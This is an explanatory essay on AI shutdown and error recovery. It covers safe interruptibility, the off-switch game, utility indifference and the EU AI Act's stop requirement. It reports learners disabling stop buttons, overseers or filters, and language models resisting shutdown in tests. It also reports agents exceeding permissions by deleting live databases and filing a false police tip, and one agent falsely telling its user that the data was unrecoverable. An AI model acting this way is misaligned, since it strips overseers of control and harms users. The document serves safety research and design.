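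The order of the steps also matters. If the software kills one agent before it blocks the creation of new ones, another agent may detect that it is missing and replace it. Ordinary cloud software can do this too. Kubernetes, for example, restarts any program that disappears while its description of the intended system still lists that program, so an operator has to change the description as well. It is usually safer to revoke the agents' access to tools first, then cancel the scheduled jobs, and then shut the programs down. Once access is revoked, even a program the operator has overlooked can do little outside its own computer, unless it holds a separate password.

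Some systems instead work like the dead man's switch on a train, stopping unless they are told to continue. Each agent's permission to act expires after, say, 60 seconds unless a central program renews it, so the operator can stop them all by ceasing to renew. This works even when a stop signal can't reach a distant machine, but a network fault would also stop every agent at once, including any that had no safe state nearby. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which shows why this method should not be used where a sudden halt is dangerous.

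None of these measures repairs what the agent has already done. They also rely on the agent not resisting. The stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation, especially since some learning systems may come to avoid interruption.

### The legal duty to provide a stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with human oversight, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". That procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state".

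Halting in a safe state matters more than having a button. A control that killed the migration agent halfway through its work would be a stop button, but it would be hard to argue that it left the system in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Providers of systems that have to keep running, such as those that help manage electricity or water supplies, will have to work out for themselves what a halt should mean.

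The duty is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A general programming agent on a developer's computer would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act would not have required a stop button for the agent that deleted the 48,000 files.

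A button would have come too late for those files anyway. Article 14 covers what people must be able to do, and automatic limits fit better under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't limit how much a system may do before someone can stop it.

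## Why a learning system may come to avoid its off switch

A warehouse robot can earn a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, or 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which its owner values more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, so the trip earns nothing. The average trip is then worth 0.5, even before counting the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay indoors. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this example to show how interrupting a machine to protect it can unintentionally change which job it learns to do.

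A learning system can do more to avoid interruptions than stay indoors. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated robot that could reach its own stop button. After being interrupted during training, it learned to leave its work, disable the button and return. It earned 9,945 points this way, slightly less than the theoretical maximum.

A learner may also disable its supervisor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a small simulation in which a "mother" interrupts a "child" with requests, and the child can switch her off. With the settings used in training, switching her off earns the child more reward once the reward for serving a request falls below about 82% of the reward for the child's own activity. When the reward for its own activity was high enough, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each version that trained it with stops. It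 almost never did so in the versions that used corrections instead.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong start by changing how the software represents an interruption. If people interrupt the robot by picking it up, its data show that trips outside often bring no reward. They propose that the software instead make the robot temporarily follow a different policy, such as turning round and going indoors, so that the data look as if the robot had chosen to go in.

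An interruption has three parts:

- The trigger, I(h), is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the history h of what has happened so far. It might be 1 when someone has pressed the button or the robot is close to a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The probability, θ, limits how often a trigger takes effect.
- The replacement policy, π_INT, determines what the agent does during the interruption.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a becomes

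θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

With θ = 0.9 and a trigger of 1, the agent follows the replacement policy 90% of the time and carries on as before the other 10%. The button is designed to fail sometimes because an agent that always had to stop at the same place could never find out what lies beyond it, and might not learn the best policy.

The definition requires θ to rise to 1 over time, but it may rise slowly. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps so far. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the button would still fail 7% of the time after a million steps, which is a high failure rate for a device meant to prevent irreparable errors.

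An agent is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every replacement policy, θ can rise to 1 in such a way that

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t grows

Here hₜ is the history of an agent that people have been interrupting. V* is the value of the best policy from that point on, and V^π is the value of the policy the agent has learned. Both values assume no further interruptions. After any number of interruptions, the agent should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only the average difference between the two values to disappear.

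### An example with two states

An agent that earns as much as it can under interruptions does not meet this definition. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example. The agent starts in state 1, where action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it there. In state 2, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier.

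Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Now suppose that interruptions take effect on at least half of the agent's visits to state 2. The second reward then averages 0.5 at most. Even if the agent earned the full reward at every later step, the total would be only

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

The true value is lower, because the interruptions continue. If the agent always takes b in state 1, it earns 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8 and never enters the state where interruptions happen. Avoiding interruptions therefore yields more reward than accepting them, and the agent's total stays permanently 0.2 below the best it could get without interruptions.

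### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target, where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

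Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose a learner in the two-state example starts with the correct estimates for a world without interruptions: 2 for a and 1.9 for b in state 1, and 2 for a and 1 for b in state 2. When the agent takes a in state 1, the Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not an interruption follows. In Sarsa, the target is also 2 if the agent takes a next, but only 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if an interruption forces it to take b. If half the visits end in an interruption, the average Sarsa target is 1.75, which is less than the 1.9 for b, so the Sarsa agent switches to b.

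The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible builds on an older theorem that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions change how often the agent tries each action, but they don't change the targets used to update the estimates. The theorem therefore still applies if θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rises slowly enough.

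Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing only its update, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. They prove that this version, called Safe-Sarsa, is safely interruptible too.

Both results depend on accurate records. If the log records that the robot went outside when the software had turned it back, going outside looks like an action that often fails, and a robot using Q-learning will learn to avoid it. Inaccurate records may be why the robot in *Enter the Matrix* learned to disable its button even though it also used a table of Q-values.

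Researchers at first explained the difference by saying that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning can learn about a different one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails, because one version of Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. How an agent responds to interruptions depends on the quantity that training optimizes. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the most total reward give the agent a reason to avoid interruptions. It can move to situations where they are rarer, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling the switch, or behave in a way that doesn't trigger them. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

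An agent trained to ignore every change to its actions will not learn to avoid interruptions, but Langlois and Everitt point out that it will not learn to avoid damaging itself either.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa cover worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes permanent errors, as does the recoverability assumption behind most of learning theory. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely many times, which is impossible in practice for all but small problems, since a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

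Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that can learn in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, including worlds where some mistakes can't be undone. But no computer can run that agent, and the proof compares it only with the best policy available from the situation it has already reached.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also assumes that the designers have given the agent a correct reward. If the reward doesn't penalize breaking shelves, a safely interruptible robot will go back to breaking them after each interruption, because it learns nothing from being stopped. The paper leaves open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a stop at 2 a.m. every night. In that case the agent should plan for the stop rather than ignore it, and put its work in order beforehand.

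### When one learner's interruptions teach another

Making each machine safely interruptible on its own is not enough when several learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. When Adam sees snow on the road, he is then afraid to brake, even though his controls still work.

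The usual definition compares a learner with the best policy, but in a group, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn. The agents must keep exploring everything, and for given estimates, states and actions, the probability of each possible update must not depend on the interruption probability θ.

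Q-learning meets this condition if every agent can see what all the others did, but not if each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, and the second agent chooses 0 in 90% of rounds. The first agent then does best by choosing 0. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1 in half the rounds, it chooses 0 only 45% of the time, and the first agent learns to choose 1 even though it was never interrupted itself.

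The remedy is to signal to every agent when an interruption has affected any of them, and to leave those steps out of the training data. In the remaining rounds, the second agent again chooses 0 in 90% of cases. Bob's car would need such a signal whenever Adam took over. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this restores dynamic safe interruptibility in their model, but interruptions can still affect which of several stable patterns of behaviour the group settles into. They leave neural networks to future work, because a network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions push the agents into.

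### The off-switch game

Under safe interruptibility, an agent learns nothing from being stopped. That makes sense when people stop a machine because it is raining, but they often press a stop button because the machine is doing something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) treats the press as evidence that it is.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that person wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it does not know. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

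Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are

acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

waiting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 2 more because the person prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, which safe interruptibility does not give it.

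People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs and error rates. If the person errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11 (about 18%). The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

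| Probability that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, no errors | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and loses if the person makes any mistakes. This is the argument's main practical weakness, because people most need to stop a machine that is confidently wrong. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies does less useful work, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

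### When the person errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines several models of imperfectly rational people and finds that a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. But this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer.

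The two kinds of human error also have different effects. If the person wrongly approves a bad action, the result is no worse than if the robot had acted without asking. The robot loses by waiting only when the person wrongly refuses a good action. Let d be the share of bad actions the person stops and f the share of good ones they refuse. Waiting then pays if

0.1 × 20 × d > 0.9 × 10 × f, or 2d > 9f

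The paid testers who had seen 50 or more permission prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. With d = 5%, the robot still does better by waiting if the person refuses fewer than about 1.1% of good actions. An inattentive reviewer who approves nearly everything therefore gives the robot little reason to bypass the switch, although the switch also provides little protection. The robot has a stronger reason to bypass it when a nervous reviewer stops many harmless actions.

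These calculations assume that asking does no harm. In the first example, even a perfect judge improves the result by only 2, so asking would not be worthwhile if the delay reduced the result by more than that.

### When the robot has information the person lacks

In the original game, the person has all the information the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may do better by bypassing a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same outcome. In their example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth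 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so they approve. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. One of the unapproved runs, on version 2.0, fails but does little harm.

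Giving the person more information can make the problem worse, because the assistant may then ask permission less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. With the extra information, the two can avoid the worst outcome and take every other opportunity, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

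If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, at least one of the best arrangements always has it defer to the person. Telling the person everything is possible when the assistant only has to distinguish two types of code, but much harder when it has read thousands of files. Partial communication can make the assistant defer less.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses the switch only when doing so gives the person a better result is still a concern, because the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything the person cares about. A designer might reasonably accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to have an assistant that always asks.

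### When learning does not lead to deference

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions whether a robot of this kind would defer even under favourable conditions. Neth first argues that the robot might not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it. Exact updating is also too slow to compute in general, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its own reasoning.

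Neth's second argument holds even if the robot values information. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and its estimate of the value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice and doing what she says is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, because the robot mishears her or she is wrong about her own wishes, this is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot does better without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If it could instead hear her answer and then decide for itself, at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said.

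One reply is that a robot with good reason to doubt the answer shouldn't defer. Neth accepts this if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to protect people from designers who specify the robot's goals badly, and specifying its initial beliefs well is probably just as hard. Another reply is that failures to defer may be rare. Neth answers that one failure could do irreversible damage, and that misleading answers are too common for anyone to assume such failures are rare.

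Uncertainty can still be useful despite this argument. In the hotel example, Alice's answer decides the matter if it is reliable enough. But the argument gives reason to doubt that a general proof is possible, because the assumptions needed to guarantee deference may be too strong to hold for real machines.

The robot's uncertainty can also run out. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already objected to relying on this uncertainty. They imagine an agent that is supposed to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It is unsure what produces satisfaction, but not whether its designers chose the right goal. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the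 person's decision about the switch. If it could learn this in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Utility indifference

An older proposal is to make the agent indifferent to being switched off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This doesn't stop the AI from misbehaving if it can take control of the detonator first. An AI that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to take control of the detonator.

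Soares and colleagues studied a version with a shutdown button. The agent pursues its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and receives a fixed payoff for shutting down if someone does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the chance of a press is 20%, and the agent can give up 1 unit of payoff either to block the button or to make sure someone presses it.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Cause a press |
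|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

An agent blocks the button if it values a press too little compared with no press, and causes a press if it values one too much. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. An agent that wants the button pressed might even misbehave on purpose so that someone presses it. Only an agent that values both outcomes equally has no reason to interfere.

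The right payoff depends on how well the work is going, so the software has to keep adjusting it by adding a compensation:

compensation = best expected value of normal work − best expected value after a press

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a flaw in this formula. Suppose an agent deletes its own shutdown code, so that the highest score it can achieve after the button is pressed falls from 10 to 0. The compensation rises by 10, so the agent's total score stays the same. If the code uses any memory the agent needs for its work, the agent can score higher by deleting it.

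Other versions have different problems. An agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25% may buy a lottery ticket and arrange to press the button only if the ticket loses. It would then calculate that the ticket has a 75% chance of winning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a method for building indifference into the model an agent uses to plan. According to the paper, deleting every source of reward would certainly make the agent indifferent, but would also make it useless.

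In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends building an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

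Safe interruptibility is closely related to indifference. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list "effective disbelief" as one aim of indifference methods, where an agent acts as if some event could never happen. In the two-state example, a compensation of 0.5 after each interruption would raise Sarsa's target from 1.5 back to 2, the same target that Safe-Sarsa reaches. Q-learning needs no compensation because its target never fell.

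| Proposal | What a stop means for the agent | Why the agent doesn't resist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Nothing | Stops don't change what it learns | It learns nothing from a justified stop |
| Off-switch game | Evidence that the action was bad | Waiting gives a better expected result | The reason disappears as confidence grows |
| Utility indifference | A change of goal, with compensation | Both outcomes are worth the same | It has no reason to keep the switch working |

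### What the theorems imply for language models

In some tests, recent language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The theorems neither predict this behaviour nor rule it out.

After training a language model on text, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning, which usually adjusts the policy directly instead of filling in a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible, so their proofs don't cover this kind of training. Langlois and Everitt's result for methods that maximize total reward is a reason for concern. If an agent earns 1 point per finished task and a supervisor stops 20% of its runs, it averages 0.8 points. A version that happened to evade the stops would average 1, and training would favour it. This pressure exists only if the stops happen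 during training, they reduce reward, and the agent can influence them.

Developers could leave the stopped runs out of the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous shortcut in ten runs and a supervisor stops it in eight of them. If the other two runs happen to go well, the shortcut will look like a success in the remaining data.

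Safe interruptibility also concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. Arbital argues that Q-learning is easy to interrupt only because it "cannot conceive of being interrupted", and that a more general intelligence is unlikely to have this limitation. A language model doesn't have it, because its training text includes many descriptions of machines that people switch off. An agent may also find an email or file describing a plan to shut it down. It could act on this information even if nobody had ever interrupted it.

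The off-switch game is also hard to apply to language models. It describes an agent that assigns probabilities to what a person wants and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. When a model writes that it is unsure what the user wants, developers can't infer from the theorem or from the objections to the game whether it will accept being stopped. They have to test each model to find out.

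## The argument for designing for error, premise by premise

Testing will not find every fault in a model, so anyone who puts an agent to work has to expect some errors. The case for designing for those errors, as Norman recommended, has five premises:

1. Some errors will get past any prevention.
2. Someone will notice them while repair is still possible.
3. The means of repair will survive the error.
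4. Keeping repair possible costs less than it saves.
5. Having it will not make people or agents careless.

If all five premises hold, designers should keep errors repairable as well as try to prevent them. A strong premise can't make up for a weak one. For example, a perfect backup is useless if nobody notices the loss until the backup has expired.

### Errors that get past prevention

Hardly anyone claims that prevention works perfectly today. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which found no method that reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that standard safety training did not remove a language model's "backdoor", an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. More generally, Dung and Mai argue that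 no safety method can be arbitrarily reliable, because every method depends on code written by people and on devices that can break.

Mathematical proof may not rule out every error, because a proof covers only what its formal statement covers, and Dung and Mai note that the statement may be too narrow. For example, a proof that an agent never deletes anything outside its own folder still holds if the agent emails the folder to a competitor. The premise also holds even if errors are rare. If a company's agents take a billion actions a year and go wrong once in a million, they still make 1,000 errors a year.

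None of this is a reason to prefer repair to prevention when the harm can't be repaired. If an agent publishes someone's medical record, the disclosure can't be undone, so prevention, though imperfect, is the only protection that person has.

### Noticing the error in time

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms.

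Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from the company on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay "unacceptable".

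Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the outcome depended on a spam filter that nobody had installed for this purpose. If a detective had read the tip in July, the consequences could have become irreversible within a day. Deleting the tip in October would not have recovered the hours spent on it or undone an interview with an innocent person. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

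The logs did at least make late discovery possible. In another case, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which a faulty set-up had connected models to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found an incident from January. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A log helps only if someone searches the right part of it, and in this case that didn't happen until about seven months after the incident.

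An error that stops a business is usually noticed quickly. When PocketOS, a company that sells software to car-rental firms, lost its database in April 2026, its founder was complaining publicly to the hosting company within ten minutes. A wrong figure in one customer's record may not stop anything, so it can go unnoticed for longer. Wang and colleagues, who found that failed agents usually ignored evidence of their errors, also found that the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the whole run.

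Designers can allow for slow detection by keeping the means of repair available for longer. Suppose that each day, someone notices half of the errors that are still undiscovered. People would then notice 75% of errors before a 48-hour backup expired, and 99% before a one-week backup expired. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the errors left after a week tend to be hard to see. The false tip went undiscovered for 72 days, so a 90-day backup would still have existed when it was found, but a 48-hour one would not.

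### How PocketOS lost its database and got it back

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS used Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine and used it to tell Railway, the hosting company, to delete a storage volume, which held the live database. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.

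Several safeguards should have prevented this or limited the damage.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| A written rule against destructive actions without permission | The agent broke it |
| Limits on what a token can do | This token covered the whole account |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | It applied on Railway's website but not to direct requests from software |
| Backups of the volume | They disappeared from the customer's view along with the volume |
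| Off-site copies for disasters | Railway kept them elsewhere, whether or not customers had set up backups |

The founder wrote in a post saved on Readwise that Railway kept the backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

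It is less clear how Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the company's account, in which all the data came back and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The account also mentions the off-site copies but doesn't specify which source Railway used. Either way, the data survived because Railway's staff could reach a copy that a request with the customer's token had not destroyed. The off-site copies were kept in case of hardware failures and natural disasters but, like Hansson's safety reserves, were also useful against failures that nobody had planned for.

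Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including deletions of backups. That is a better remedy than a stricter rule for the agent. The agent later produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but a language model's explanation of its own action is only more text and is little help in preventing the next mistake.

Whether other losses could be reversed also depended on what the error had left intact. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, without permission, deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a business community. It then told him that the data couldn't be restored. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that this was false, and that checkpoints reversed the deletion. Someone who had believed the agent might have given up, or built a new database over the old one. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's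 documentation before answering. A restore command that people can find and use without asking the agent would be safer, because it would work even if the agent were wrong again.

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing sources, blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* gives both accounts. Although the disputed cause makes the case poor evidence about agents, it is good evidence about backups, because TV4's programme director said that one had failed. Priestley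 (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again.

In an older case that did not involve AI, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts programmers' projects, accidentally deleted the company's main database in January 2017. Staff then discovered that several of their backup systems did not work, as Tokar (2026) describes in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*.

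| Case | Lost | What survived | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | Main database | A copy made for a test system | About six hours of data |
| Replit, 2025 | A customer's database | Checkpoints | Apparently little |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Live database | Data that only Railway could recover | A 30-hour outage |
| TV4, 2026 | Finished edit | Raw footage | Premiere moved from November to 2027 |

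In at least three of the four cases, people wrongly believed for a time that they had a working backup or that they had none. The premise that the means of repair will survive is therefore hard to check in advance, except by regularly restoring a backup as a test. These cases also can't show how often repair succeeds, since reporters are more likely to write about a dramatic loss or rescue than a routine restore.

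### Ten safeguards that share a cause

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. James Reason, Norman's collaborator on slips and mistakes, compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Dung and Mai give the arithmetic. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together with probability

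0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001, or once in ten billion cases

This holds only if they fail independently. If all ten always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. Suppose that each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but that in 1% of cases a shared cause, such as a stolen password, disables them all. In the other 99% of cases each one fails independently with probability 0.09/0.99, or 1/11. The chance that n safeguards all fail is then

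0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)ⁿ

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

With the shared cause, ten safeguards fail together 100 million times as often as they would independently, and they protect no better than two independent ones. Adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 1%, but adding one that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 0.5%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

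They checked seven ways of aligning AI systems, including training on human feedback and having two models debate in front of a judge, against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the methods fail. It covers training methods rather than backups or stop buttons, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

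For an agent, the most likely shared cause is its own access. The chance of losing data for good is

P(agent deletes the original) × P(backup is gone, given that deletion)

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per year of deleting a database by mistake, and the backup is unusable 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. The firm then has a 0.05% chance per year of losing its data, or about one loss in 2,000 years. If one command from the agent can delete both the database and the backup, even an equally well-made backup will almost always be lost too, and the firm can expect to lose its data about once in 100 years.

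Stops, like backups, should therefore be outside the agent's reach. The agent should not be able to delete or disable either one with its own passwords or with any it could find on the same machine. A live duplicate is also within reach if it copies each deletion from the original.

Complete separation is impossible because someone must still be able to delete backups, if only to save space or comply with privacy law. A delay and a second account held by a person make it much less likely that one error will delete them. A dependency further up is also easy to overlook. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes an Australian fund with $124 billion whose data Google Cloud deleted by mistake. Google's copies in other regions did not help, and the fund recovered its data from a backup with another company. A note added in 2026 reports that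 on 20 May Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the company offline, less than a month after Railway had rescued PocketOS.

### What repair costs and what it saves

A backup has to be worth paying for. The expected saving in a year is

p × n × s × (L − R) − k

Here p is the chance of a serious error, n the chance that someone notices it in time, s the chance that the means of repair survive, L the loss without repair, R the loss that remains after repair, and k the yearly cost of keeping repair possible.

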